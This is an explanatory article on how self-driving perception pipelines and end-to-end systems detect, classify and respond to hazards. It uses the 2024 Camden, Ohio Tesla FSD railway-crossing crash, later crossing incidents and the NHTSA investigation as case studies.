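# Edge cases in self-driving perception: how a car can detect a hazard and still not respond to it

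## How a driving system turns sensor data into action

Self-driving perception is the part of an automated car's software that turns readings from cameras, radar and other sensors into a description of the car's surroundings, including where the road runs, what is on it and how those things are moving. Other software uses that description to choose a path and control the steering, throttle and brakes. Modern perception software consists largely of neural networks, which learn from large collections of example scenes instead of following hand-written rules about what a lorry or a cyclist looks like. The situations in those examples, and how often each one appears, make up the network's training distribution.

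An edge case is a rare situation that a driving system handles badly or that its designers never planned for. There are a great many kinds of edge case, which engineers call the long tail, so a car can meet one fairly often even though each kind is rare. If a thousand kinds each turn up once in a million kilometres, a car meets one about every thousand kilometres.

Accounts of crashes often fail to distinguish between detection, classification and response. Detection means registering that something is in a particular place, whether or not the software identifies it. Classification assigns the detected thing to a category such as truck, pedestrian or train. Response is what the car then does, such as braking, steering, waiting or continuing. A car can detect a hazard and still drive into it, and "the car didn't see it" is frequently a guess about which step failed. The public record does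 not establish which step failed in the 2024 crash at a foggy railway crossing near Camden, Ohio.

### One object through a conventional pipeline

The conventional design is a chain of separate programs, each passing its output to the next. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026), a narrative review, divides the chain into sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) gives much the same sequence, with perception covering the detection and classification of objects and the estimation of their positions and velocities.

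Suppose that at dusk a car travelling at 90 km/h (25 metres per second) is 100 metres behind a horse-drawn cart moving at 3 metres per second. The gap closes at 22 metres per second. With firm braking, at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 40 metres of that gap to slow to the cart's speed. That leaves 60 metres, or 2.7 seconds, for the system to get from sensor data to braking.

Cameras first record colour and texture, while lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar measures range and speed and, as Kapse notes, keeps working in bad weather. The cart's dark wood gives the camera little contrast against a dark hedge. The radar may pick up a weak echo from the cart, but if the camera data contains nothing to match it, the software that merges the sensor data may discard the echo as clutter before any network can recognise the cart.

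If enough signal remains, a detection network proposes a box around the cart and gives it a confidence score, say 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The software then discards every box that scores below a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.5, it discards the cart's box, and the later stages receive no record of the cart.

The same network usually also classifies objects, choosing from a fixed list of categories that probably has no entry for a horse-drawn cart. It might label the cart a truck, a cyclist or a pedestrian, and the label may change from one image to the next. Kapse points out that a detector typically passes on only a box and a class label, not the rest of the scene. That output can't show that a horse is shying at the verge, which would be obvious to a human driver.

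Next, a tracker links the boxes from successive images into one object and uses that object's history to estimate its speed and direction. If the label flips between "truck" and "cyclist", a badly designed tracker may treat each flip as a new object with no history. The car then lacks the speed estimate it needs, even though it has detected the object repeatedly.

The prediction module forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds, and the forecast may depend on the object's label. A truck moving at walking pace on a fast road has probably just pulled out and will speed up, while a cart will stay slow. If the system labels a cart as a truck, the module can forecast that the cart will soon pull away and that the car won't need to slow down.

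The planner then chooses a path, weighing the risk of a collision against comfort, progress and the chance of a false detection. It may wait for another image or two before braking hard. The control layer turns the plan into brake pressure. Even if every step eventually produces the right result, the car responds too late if the whole process takes four seconds and only 2.7 are available.

In this design, errors in one module affect the modules after it. Kapse gives the example of a misclassified traffic light, which leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision even though the planner worked as designed. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of published systems by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes a subtler fault, in which engineers may tune a perception module to score well on detection measures that are only weakly related to driving. For example, a benchmark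 can give the same weight to missing a parked car two streets away as to missing a cart directly ahead.

If a modular driving system logged each module's output, an investigator can check whether the detector produced a box, what label the box carried and what the predictor did with it. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls this ability to pinpoint the malfunctioning module the main advantage of the modular approach.

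### Label sets, thresholds and false alarms

Engineers fix the label set, the list of categories a network can output, before training starts. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the consequence with a classifier that has labels only for dogs and cats and then receives a picture of a fox. A standard classifier divides a total score of 1 among its labels. It has no label for "neither", so it may well classify the fox as a dog with a high confidence score. A cut-off based only on confidence would not catch this error.

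Designers can reduce the problem by adding an "unknown object" category, or by having the network estimate which parts of the space ahead are occupied, regardless of what is there. The car can then brake for an object without identifying it, but it loses the information that identification would provide, mainly how the object is likely to move.

The threshold is the cut-off on the confidence score. Lowering it produces more false positives, where the car reacts to hazards that aren't there, and raising it produces more false negatives, where the car misses real hazards. Better sensors or a better network can reduce both kinds of error, but for a given network, the engineer can only trade one for the other.

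A car that braked whenever there might be an obstacle would often brake for nothing, even with a low error rate. If a system checks for an obstacle once a second and gives a false alarm on 1 check in 1,000, the car will brake unnecessarily about every 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes. If the system checks ten times a second with the same error rate per check, the interval falls to 100 seconds.

Because real hazards are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most emergency stops unnecessary. Suppose a system checks for obstacles once per second and raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 checks. Suppose also that one second in every ten hours of driving contains a real obstacle that requires emergency braking, and that the system nearly always catches it. Ten hours contain 36,000 checks, so the car would make about 37 emergency stops, 36 of them unnecessary. To reduce false stops to one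 per thousand hours, the system would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 3.6 million checks.

A common remedy is to require confirmation, for example by braking only after two alarms in a row. If the errors are independent, the false-alarm rate then falls to 1 in a million, and the car brakes needlessly about once every 278 hours. But the errors usually aren't independent, because a shadow that causes a false alarm in one image tends to cause another in the next. Confirmation also takes time, and in the cart example an extra second uses up 22 of the 60 metres available.

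Guan and colleagues note that emergency braking that triggers too often creates discomfort and a risk of rear-end collisions, and that an over-cautious safety monitor can leave a car frozen in place. Manufacturers therefore have a legitimate reason to suppress weak detections, but doing so can hide a real object. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), Hodge, Paterson and Habli of the University of York propose that developers should specify a false positive rate at a given true positive rate, because a requirement for a "robust" detector is too vague to test.

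### What changes in an end-to-end system

An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one trained network, or several networks trained together, that turns sensor data into a driving path. Kapse describes an early example, a 1989 research vehicle called ALVINN. It fed a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a coarser laser image into a layer of 29 artificial neurons, and used the output to set how sharply to turn, without producing a list of objects in between.

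Today's versions are much larger, and most have more internal structure. According to Guan and colleagues, many influential designs keep an intermediate representation, such as a bird's-eye map of the scene, a grid of occupied space or a set of object candidates. They are end-to-end because training adjusts this representation to improve the final driving plan. Training uses errors in the plan to adjust the perception part as well as the planning part, so perception learns to preserve information that helps the car drive. This can fix the weakness of the box-and-label message. If human drivers in the training data slowed down behind carts, the network can learn to do the same without having a label for carts.

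Optimising the whole driving stack jointly also makes it harder to tell whether the car recognised the cart. If the car fails to brake, the network's internal numbers may never have distinguished the cart from the hedge. They may have distinguished the two, but the planning part gave the difference no weight because so few training examples connected that pattern with braking. Or the network may have relied on a shortcut. Guan and colleagues cite work in which driving models scored well on recorded trips while relying heavily on the car's own motion instead of the camera images. These three failures look identical from outside. For Guan and colleagues, the serious version of the "black box" complaint is that failures are hard to trace to one part of a jointly optimised stack.

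An end-to-end system may also produce object boxes for a screen or a log, but a correct box does not guarantee a safe action, nor does it by itself prove that the planner used it. Similarly, if a system explains its driving in words, the explanation may not match the process that produced the path.

This description applies only to a limited extent to cars on sale. Guan and colleagues left out proprietary systems whose makers disclose too little for comparison, so their survey covers published designs. Most of what is known about the system in a particular commercial car comes from its maker's statements and from investigations.

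### Three ways for a scene to be unfamiliar

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs from the training data in appearance, in kind or in how its elements are combined. Some edge cases are OOD, but the two terms don't mean the same thing. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car is a dangerous edge case but usually not OOD, because any decent training set contains examples. Thin mist may be OOD because the training data lacks it, and still make almost no difference.

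Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, try to tie the whole subject to training data. (They write "corner case" where others write "edge case".) Older schemes sorted difficult scenes by example, and the results could be odd: one of them listed a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the systems that BMW and Daimler sold for hands-off driving worked only in traffic jams. Schmidt and colleagues instead call an input x with correct label y a corner case when

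P(x, y) ≈ 0,

where P is the distribution of the training data. It follows that a corner case exists only relative to a particular data set. Add enough foggy pictures to the training data and fog stops being one.

The simplest kind of unfamiliar input is a familiar object that looks different. Fog, night, a wet lens or a new camera changes the whole image, but a truck in it is still a truck. Schmidt and colleagues call this a covariate corner case: the probability of the image, P(x), is close to zero, although the probability of its contents, P(y), is not. Such cases vary in severity. The researchers tested two networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using images with three densities of artificial fog. The better network's regions overlapped the correct ones by an average of 75.8 per cent in the thinnest fog and 68.5 per cent in the thickest. A separate detector for unfamiliar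 images had difficulty with thin fog but identified thick fog easily, so in this test it mostly missed the images where fog reduced the network's accuracy least.

An image can look ordinary as a whole but have one patch containing a kind of object that was absent from the training data, like the fox or, quite possibly, the cart. Schmidt and colleagues classify this as a semantic corner case, where P(y) is close to zero.

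The remaining kind is the hardest to define. It covers familiar things in a new combination, or under a rule that the system has not learned. Sofas and motorways can both be common in the data while a sofa on a motorway never appears. P(x, y) can therefore be near zero even when neither P(x) nor P(y) is, a case that falls between the two definitions above. Schmidt and colleagues say that whether this is a corner case depends on the model. If a network's recognition of an object depends on its surroundings, a known object in a strange place behaves like an unknown one; otherwise, there is no corner case. That seems right for perception, but it leaves out the response. A network may label every object correctly while the planner has never learned what the combination requires. Schmidt and colleagues' example of knowledge that a single image cannot supply is that one should drive slowly past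 parked cars because a child may appear.

The literature does not agree on names for all this, which matters when comparing results.

| Kind of unfamiliarity | Schmidt and colleagues | Hodge and colleagues | Tamang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar thing, different appearance | Covariate corner case | Covariate shift | Covariate shift |
| New kind of thing | Semantic corner case | Label shift, one form of semantic shift | Semantic shift |
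| Familiar things, new combination | Depends on the model | No single term | No single term |
| Same scene, different correct answer | Largely outside the definition | Concept shift, another form of semantic shift | Semantic shift |

The papers also disagree about which probabilities change when a new class appears. Tamang and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in P(y | x), the probability of a label given an image, and count the arrival of a new class as such a change. Hodge and colleagues define the arrival of a new class as a change in P(y) that leaves P(x | y), the appearance of each class, unchanged. They reserve a change in P(y | x) for cases where the meaning of a label changes. Two papers can therefore both report success against "semantic shift" after testing different things.

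Rules of the road don't fit well into any of these columns. Hodge and colleagues list a US car imported into Britain among the causes of covariate shift, because vehicles, weather and road layout all differ. But moving the car to Britain also changes the correct action. When the camera shows the same empty two-lane road, the car should now drive in the left-hand lane, and a detector that looks only for unusual images would find nothing to flag.

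### Supervised cars, driverless cars and the operational design domain

The consequences of a missed hazard depend on whether a human is also watching the road. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), classifies driving systems by how much of the driving they do and what the human must do. At Level 2, the system continuously assists with steering and speed while the human drives and monitors. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system despite its name. At Level 3, the system drives, and the human must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system needs no human driver within a limited service area, which is how robotaxis operate. At Level 5, it needs none on any road.

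The levels describe roles more than competence. Someone who doesn't watch the road while using a driver-assistance feature still has the role of driver under the industry standard, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. In a Level 2 car, the human is in effect the last stage of the pipeline. In the cart example, that person has the same 2.7 seconds as the software, minus the time it takes to realise that the software won't brake.

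Every such feature has an operational design domain, which Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains as when and where its designers intend it to function, such as on certain roads, at certain speeds and in certain weather. Hodge and colleagues warn that nobody can assume the safety guarantees hold outside that domain. The system can also fail within it. In their example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market, a Chinese sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign is within the domain, but the model may not have learned it because it appears in only a handful of training images. The training process may also fail to teach the model a sign that is present in the data. A notice telling drivers where not to use the system addresses only the first of these problems, because the other two occur within the domain.

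Developers often assume that the inputs a system receives in use will come from the same distribution as its training data. Hodge and colleagues call this the closed-world assumption, and on public roads it eventually fails. In the United States, whether anyone outside the company learns how it failed depends largely on the regulator.

### How US investigations and recalls work

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation begins with complaints, manufacturers' reports and other crash data. The agency's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) describes how staff then rank a suspected problem by how often it occurs and how badly it can hurt people, with a higher rank if the driver gets little or no warning. If the evidence looks sufficient, they open a preliminary evaluation and send the manufacturer a letter demanding technical information. If they need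 more testing or analysis, they upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, in which they may also question competing manufacturers and use the agency's test centre.

Legally, a defect is safety-related when it poses an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in one. If the evidence points to such a defect and the manufacturer doesn't act, the agency can send a letter requesting a recall, and can then make a formal finding and order one. The process rarely gets that far because the manufacturer usually files a recall first, which the agency calls an "influenced recall". In 2019 the office handled 966 recalls and only 88 formal investigations.

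The manufacturer must file a Part 573 report within five working days of when it knew or should have known of the defect. In the report, it describes the defect, the affected vehicles and the proposed remedy. Much of what the public learns about a perception failure is therefore the responsible company's own account, with no official finding to support it. An open investigation is even weaker evidence of a defect, since the agency closes cases when it does not find enough evidence of one.

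NHTSA investigations are slow. The agency's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives target times of eight months for a preliminary evaluation and 18 months for an engineering analysis. The old targets were 120 days and one year, and Motor1's *Feds Fault NHTSA On Failure To Meet Deadlines For Safety Investigations* reported that government auditors found 33 of 35 sampled investigations from 2018 to 2021 had missed them. A manufacturer can replace its driving software several times during an investigation, so the version being investigated may no longer be on the road when the case closes.

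Manufacturers often fix defects in automated driving systems through a software recall, which is a formal defect filing resolved by a software update, frequently over the air. In traditional recalls, cars go unrepaired when owners don't bring them in, which the law doesn't require them to do. Over-the-air updates largely solve that problem, but the new software may not fix the fault. The agency can open a recall query to investigate whether the manufacturer notified owners properly and gave them an adequate remedy. Opening one on a driving system means the agency has reason to doubt that the recall was enough. (The 2020 document classes recall queries as administrative investigations, along with audit queries, which check whether a company submits its required safety data on time. The agency's current page lists recall queries as defect investigations, with a target of eight months.)

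## A train in fog: the Camden crash and Tesla's railroad crossing failures

On the morning of 8 May 2024, Craig Doty II was driving alone near Camden, Ohio, in a Tesla with FSD engaged. A freight train was crossing the road ahead in fog. The car held its speed until Doty braked hard and steered right. It hit the crossing arm, the barrier that lowers across the road when a train is near, and skidded off the road. Millions of people have since watched video of the crash.

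### What the Camden record contains

Most of what the public knows about the crash comes from one NBC News article, which NBC San Diego republished as *A Tesla owner says his car's 'self-driving' technology failed to detect*. NBC's reporters had Doty's account, video from the car's cameras, a police report and a crash report from Tesla. Tesla generates such reports from data its cars send to its servers, and drivers can request them.

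Tesla's report is the best evidence of the four, because it comes from the car's data and from a company with no reason to exaggerate the fault. It shows the car in FSD mode at around 60 mph in a 55 mph zone until Doty slammed on the brakes and turned the wheel. It also shows that the system had registered his hands on the wheel just before. The police report is weaker evidence about the software, since the officer wrote that the car was in a "fully autonomous" mode, which FSD is not.

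According to both Doty and Tesla's report, the driver steered the car in the last-second swerve. On this evidence, FSD did not respond to the train. Later retellings are less clear about who steered. The Independent's *Tesla owner says car in 'full self-driving mode' failed to detect* describes heavy fog and a car that swerves at the last second, which could leave the impression that the software reacted.

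NBC reported that the video shows the moving boxcars and the flashing red signals at least five seconds before the crash. At 60 mph, or 27 metres per second, a car covers 134 metres in five seconds, or about 120 if Doty was braking for the last two of them. Firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, the rate in the earlier cart example, stops a car from that speed in 60 metres. A system that detected the train as early as a viewer of the video can would have had between two and three seconds before it had to start braking. If the road was wet and the car could manage only 4 metres per second squared, the stopping distance grows to 90 metres and the margin falls to between one and two seconds, which is tight but long enough for a driving computer.

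Doty had those seconds too. He told NBC that he had driven about 20,000 miles with FSD, that it was usually more cautious than he was, and that "you do get complacent". As the train came into view, he thought there was no way the car didn't see it. A driver in that position has to notice the hazard and then conclude that the software won't act, and the second step uses up braking distance. Doty accepted that the crash was his fault and pleaded no contest to a citation for failure to control the vehicle, but he still called the system defective.

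The record doesn't show what the software detected. The parts of Tesla's report that NBC describes cover the driving mode, the speed, the driver's hands, and his use of the pedals and wheel. NBC mentions no list of detected objects, no label for the train, and no record of whether the software classified the crossing signals as lit or dark. Doty thought "the damn car didn't recognize the train", and headlines said the car failed to detect one. Both claims are inferences from the fact that the car didn't brake.

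### Four explanations for a car that does not brake

The car may not have detected the train. Fog lowers contrast, so a camera network could have failed to detect grey boxcars with enough confidence to pass its threshold. People can see the train in the video, but they already know it is there, so this doesn't show that the car could detect it. Still, a train across the whole road is a large target, and the red lamps are meant to stand out in bad weather.

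Those lamps are dark when no train is coming, so if a network misses them when they are lit, its output is the same as it would be at a crossing that is safe to drive over. Nothing then prompts the rest of the system to slow the car. An ordinary traffic light, by contrast, always shows something, so the car can slow down if it detects the light but can't read it.

Another possibility is that the software detected the train too late. Doty steered off the road instead of stopping on it, which suggests that he had less than a full stopping distance left. If so, the car had already passed the last point at which the software could have stopped it short of the train, and it was still doing about 60. Any detection after that point came too late to prevent a collision by braking alone, and would look the same as no detection in a log of speed and pedal use. Because Doty intervened, nobody knows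 whether FSD would have braked half a second later.

Misclassification is hard to rule out, because a boxcar looks a lot like a truck's trailer. If the network had no label for trains, or did not choose it, the system may have treated the train as a truck crossing the road. Holding speed is reasonable when a truck is crossing 130 metres ahead, because trucks clear a junction in a few seconds, but not when the road is still blocked at 70 metres. To keep holding speed, the planner would have had to wrongly predict, again and again, that the road was about to clear. A tracker that mistook each boxcar for a new vehicle would produce that error, because each boxcar does leave the road within moments, and another takes its place. The planner could also have received a weak detection of a large object and ignored it to avoid braking hard on what might be an empty road.

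The remaining explanation is that a system may detect the lamps, the arm and the train without having firmly learned to stop for them. A driver must stop for flashing crossing signals even when no train is in view. This explanation can be tested without Tesla's logs, because it predicts the same failure on clear days.

Tesla's centre screen draws the road users and signals around the car, but it doesn't establish whether a train affected the driving decision, though owners often treat it as a record of what the software has recognised. If it drew a passing train as a row of trucks, that would suggest that whatever network feeds the screen had no category for trains, or did not use it. The train could still have affected the decision, because a row of trucks across the road is also something to stop for. A correctly drawn train would not prove that the software used it in that decision. NBC's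 article doesn't say what Doty's screen showed.

NHTSA treats what the screen shows and how the car drives as separate matters. In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter about traffic violations by FSD, the agency asked Tesla for recordings of the centre display and, separately, for what the system had perceived and planned to do. It also asked Tesla to describe conflicts between what the system indicates to the driver and its planned response.

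### Crossings where nobody reported fog

The earliest comparable incident involved Doty's own car. He told NBC that in November 2023, six months before the crash, it came out of a sharp turn and did not slow for a moving train. He managed to stop, but only after hitting the crossbar and damaging his windshield. He blamed the turn. NBC saw his exchanges with a Tesla insurance adjuster from the time, which describe the incident in detail, so he did not invent the story after the Camden crash.

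In September 2025 NBC published a wider investigation. According to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025), six FSD users described problems at rail crossings, four of them supplied video, and NBC's reporters found seven more videos online, the earliest from June 2023. In one post, a test rider in a Tesla robotaxi said the employee in the front seat had to intervene. Futurism reports that NBC also collected about 40 written complaints from sites such as Reddit and X.

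One of the six, Italo Frigoli, took NBC to a crossing where his car had nearly driven into a train more than a month earlier. According to Futurism's retelling, FSD again failed to respond to an oncoming train, and he had to brake hard. This is probably the most informative case in the record because outsiders were present and the fault recurred at the same place, which would be unlikely if it were a random lapse.

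Two other cases in NBC's reporting show a different fault, in which the car stopped and then set off again. Jared Cleaver, who drives a 2021 Model 3 in Oakland, California, said that his car stopped completely at a crossing and then "jumped forward like it was going to go". In a video from another owner, the car waits at flashing signals. As the arms come down, a traffic light at a junction beyond the tracks turns green, and the car accelerates towards the tracks until the driver brakes, seconds before a double-decker train passes.

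The car in that video had stopped, so something in the scene or the map data had prompted it to stop. That makes non-detection a poor explanation for its behavior. The obvious explanation is that the software attached the green light to the wrong stopping place, or let it override the crossing signals. That fault would probably be in the part of the system that relates signals to lanes and decides which signal governs the car's next move, so a better camera would not fix it.

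In June 2025 a Tesla drove onto a double-track crossing in eastern Pennsylvania and got stuck (Futurism's summary puts the event in July). The family inside got out, and minutes later a freight train clipped the side of the car, breaking a mirror. The car ended up on the rails instead of driving across them, so the fault may have been in deciding where the road went. The crash is weak evidence about whether FSD obeys crossing signals.

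Electrek's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' drives through railroad crossing barriers in viral video* covers a clip from near West Covina, California, that an owner, Laushi Liu, posted on 8 March 2026. The arms had just come down when the Model 3 drove through them at 23 mph without slowing. The driver braked at about the moment of impact. Jalopnik's *Stopping Safely At A Railroad Crossing Still Too Much* adds that the car had just turned onto the road with the crossing, which resembles Doty's November incident. A car travelling at 23 mph needs about 9 metres to stop under firm braking, so speed does little to explain the failure to stop.

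In the April case from Texas, Joshua Brown's car was standing at a crossing with the arm down, the lights flashing and a train in the distance. Electrek's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' crashed through railroad gate seconds before train* reports an account in which the car accelerated on its own, and Brown then floored the accelerator because he judged that he was safer across the tracks than on them. The car broke through the arm and, by Electrek's reading of the video, cleared the rails less than two seconds before the train passed. Tesla took the car away for inspection and has not publicly given a cause. CarPro's *Driver says Tesla moved on its own through path of train* leaves open whether the software, the driver or both set the car moving.

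In late August 2026, the motoring journalist Lei Xing posted a clip of his car approaching a crossing at 9 mph with the self-driving indicator on. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* describes flashing signals, a visible train and an audible horn. The car slowed but kept moving towards the tracks, and Xing braked. He told Electrek that he was running version 14.3.7, then the newest release. A car at 9 mph can stop in less than 2 metres once the brakes engage, so FSD might have stopped by itself at the last moment if Xing had not braked.

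These cases differ a good deal in how far anyone has checked them.

| Case | What supports it | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Camden, May 2024 | Tesla's crash report, the car's video, a police report | What the software detected |
| Frigoli's crossing, 2025 | Repeat of the failure with NBC present | Why it failed there |
| Pennsylvania, June 2025 | Press accounts of the collision and the car's rescue from serious damage | Any log showing what FSD did |
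| West Covina, March 2026 | Owner's video showing FSD mode and speed | Software version, and Tesla's data |
| Texas, April 2026 | Owner's account and video | Whether the software or the driver started the movement |
| Version 14.3.7, August 2026 | Driver's account and video | Whether the car would have stopped unaided |
| About 40 online complaints | Owners' posts | Nearly everything, including whether FSD was on |

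### How much the other failures weaken the fog explanation

No published account of the later cases cites fog as a cause, and video from several of them clearly shows the train or the crossing arms. A Tesla on FSD can therefore fail at a crossing without fog. This counts against the most reassuring explanation for the Camden crash, that the system was otherwise competent and fog kept its cameras from seeing the train.

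It doesn't count against it decisively. Let p be the chance that the software fails to stop at an active crossing in clear air, and q the chance that it fails in fog like Camden's. If fog only ever adds failures, then the share of failures in fog that would not have happened in clear air is

(q − p) / q.

If q is one half and p is 1 in 1,000, fog accounts for 99.8 per cent of the failures that happen in fog, and the clear-weather videos are nearly irrelevant to Camden. If p is instead 1 in 4, fog accounts for only half of those failures. The argument therefore depends on p, for which there is no public figure.

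Estimating p requires counting how often cars on FSD meet an active crossing and stop properly. Mileage can't replace that count, because a car can drive for months without meeting a train, and most crossings it reaches are inactive. Even NHTSA, in its letter to Tesla, asks for miles driven with FSD engaged but not for the number of crossings. Owners post the approaches that go wrong but don't film the hundreds of routine stops. Forty complaints could come from a system that fails at one active crossing in ten or at one in a hundred thousand.

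Some evidence suggests that p isn't tiny, at least at certain crossings. Doty's car failed twice within about 20,000 miles on FSD, and Frigoli's failed again when he went back. But NBC sought out people with this problem, so neither man's experience is a fair sample. A safer conclusion is that the failure rate varies a lot between crossings, depending on things like a turn just before the tracks or a traffic light just after them. The obvious experiment was to test whether FSD would stop at the Camden crossing on a clear day, but nobody has publicly done this. A test now would be of little use because Tesla has replaced the software several times since the crash.

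That replacement is a further reason for caution, because a failure on version 14.3.7 in 2026 can't show what an older version did in 2024. The later record does support the claim that several years of Tesla's software have mishandled crossings for reasons other than visibility. If the same weakness was already present in May 2024, fog may have made it worse or may have played no part.

### Training examples and a release note

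Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of automated cars, told NBC that "the only possible explanation" was too little training on crossings. Other experts made the same guess, which Carscoops rightly describes as speculation. Futurism finds it plausible because crossings vary so much. Some have gates and lights, while others have only a sign and paint on the road. But Futurism also points out that this variety doesn't excuse driving toward a train at a fully equipped crossing.

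Koopman's claim that the failures come from a lack of training is nearly empty if taken broadly, because almost any failure in a learned system could be described that way. If it means that Tesla's data held too few crossings, it is too strong, because other explanations remain. The car that moved off on a distant green light may have been trained on plenty of crossings and still not have learned which signal applied to it. A high threshold for emergency braking could also keep a car from braking for a hazard it had correctly detected.

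More training footage might not help much if little of it shows active crossing signals. Most recordings of people driving over a railroad crossing show them continuing without stopping, because no train is coming. A system that learns to imitate drivers would get far more examples of driving across than of waiting at a lowered gate, and adding footage of ordinary crossings would reinforce that behaviour. It needs examples with active signals, including difficult ones in which the train is still out of sight or a traffic light beyond the tracks is green. Tesla has not published how many of these its training data contains, so outsiders can't check this theory.

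Commentators have read too much into a line in the release notes for FSD version 14.3. According to Electrek, Tesla said that this version improved the handling of "rare and unusual objects extending, hanging, or leaning into the vehicle path". Tesla began rolling it out the day after Brown's car went through the arm in Texas, and several observers took the phrase to refer to crossing arms. Electrek went further, saying the wording reveals how Tesla frames these failures internally.

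If anything, the timing suggests that the change was not a reaction to the Texas crash, because a company can't write, train and test a new version overnight. It may have been a response to earlier crashes. A lowered crossing arm fits the description quite well, but so does an overhanging branch or a ladder on a van, and the notes do not mention railways.

Xing's near miss on 14.3.7 is not a clean test of that claim either, because the car could have become much better at avoiding protruding objects and still have ignored the crossing signals. Electrek argues that the wording should cover "a lowered gate or a moving train", but a moving train does not hang or lean into a lane, and flashing lamps beside the road don't enter it at all. If Xing's account is right, the newest software could still approach an active crossing in a way that made its driver brake, so version 14.3 had not solved the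 crossing problem, though Tesla never quite said that it had.

### What Waymo does differently

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, told NBC that its cars carry audio receivers that can pick up the sound of a train, and that its training facility has model railway crossings. NBC found no customers complaining about Waymo cars at crossings.

Both measures address explanations proposed for the Camden crash. Microphones can pick up a train's horn even when fog hides the train from the cameras. At Camden, though, the boxcars were already passing and the locomotive had presumably crossed the road some time earlier, so its horn might have been little help by then. Detecting the horn would have been more useful in Xing's case, where it was loud and the train was still approaching. Practice crossings let engineers stage combinations of conditions that rarely occur in ordinary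 driving, and repeat them after every software change.

The absence of complaints is weak evidence that any of this works. Waymo's cars operate within limited service areas, so they may encounter fewer kinds of crossing. Their passengers also have less reason than a supervising Tesla owner to watch for a missed signal or post dashcam footage. Comparing the two companies would require knowing how many active crossings each company's cars have encountered, and the NBC findings don't include that number for either.

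### Tesla's position

Tesla did not respond when NBC asked about Camden. The company generally holds the driver responsible, and says on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. On that view, Doty's crash was a failure of supervision, and Doty partly agreed. But on the same page, Tesla also promised that the car would be able to drive itself "almost anywhere with minimal driver intervention", which is hard to reconcile with relying on the driver to notice a train.

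According to Electrek, Tesla also claims that supervised FSD is seven times safer than the average US driver, with one crash every 5 to 7 million miles compared with about one every 660,000 miles for human drivers. Even if that were correct, FSD could still perform poorly at crossings, which make up a tiny part of all driving. Tesla doesn't break the figure down by type of incident, say how it counts cases in which FSD switches off seconds before a crash, or share the underlying data with outside researchers.

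The figure also reflects the driver and the software together. When Xing or Frigoli brakes in time, no crash enters the statistics, so the driver's attention improves the software's record. A letter released by Senator Markey's office (2026) in June 2026 cited a Reuters investigation and called Tesla's safety statistics misleading and incomplete. It also said that gaps in NHTSA's own data collection let such claims go unchallenged.

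### The senators' letter and the federal investigation

Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal had already written to NHTSA's administrator on 29 September 2025, two weeks after the NBC investigation, to demand a formal investigation into the crossing failures. In the letter, which Senator Markey's office (2025) published, they complained that the agency had only acknowledged the incidents and talked to the manufacturer. They asked NHTSA to consider restricting FSD to the roads and weather for which Tesla designed it and requiring a less misleading name.

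The senators took their evidence from the press, mostly NBC, and add no new incidents. They also say that FSD drove through the crossing arm in Camden, but according to Tesla's report, Doty braked and steered before the impact. The senators' argument about severity is still sound. An illegal lane change usually causes no harm or only a minor collision, while a car on the tracks can kill its occupants and endanger the people on the train. A failure rate that regulators might tolerate for lane markings could be far too high for crossings.

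NHTSA opened an investigation on 7 October 2025, eight days after the letter, but not the one the senators had asked for. The opening document, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), cites complaints, media reports and manufacturers' mandatory crash reports as the reasons. It lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths, and covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars. Most of the reports are about cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes. The document mentions railroad crossings once, among the other situations the investigation will cover.

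The red-light cases are still relevant to the crossings. In at least some of them, FSD seems to have stopped completely at a red light and then driven into the junction while the light was still red, the same pattern Cleaver described in Oakland. Several incidents also happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which led NHTSA to think the problem might be repeatable, much as Frigoli's crossing suggested for trains. NHTSA says Tesla has since taken action at Joppa but doesn't say what it did, and a fix for one junction might leave the same fault at others like it.

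Railroad crossings had become more prominent in NHTSA's investigation by 3 December 2025, when the agency sent Tesla its information request. The letter's definition of the alleged defect includes violations of signals, signs and markings at railroad crossings, and Tesla must state for every incident whether it happened at one. The file had grown to 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. These 80 reports may relate to the alleged defect, but NHTSA had not yet established what happened in each, so Electrek overstates the evidence when it calls them 80 documented violations.

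For every incident with a confirmed or alleged crash, NHTSA wants a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. The Camden crash appears to fall within the request, and its timeline would cover the last 800 metres of the approach. Each timeline has to show how the software perceived and classified any traffic signals, whether it got them right, whether they conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. NHTSA also asks how FSD uses map data in general. Crossings don't move, so in fog the car could use a map to anticipate one before its cameras can see it.

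A full answer from Tesla could establish whether the software detected the red lamps at Camden. It might not establish whether the software detected the train, because Tesla must specifically report only the perception of signals, signs and lane markings. Trains would be covered only by a general request for other material details.

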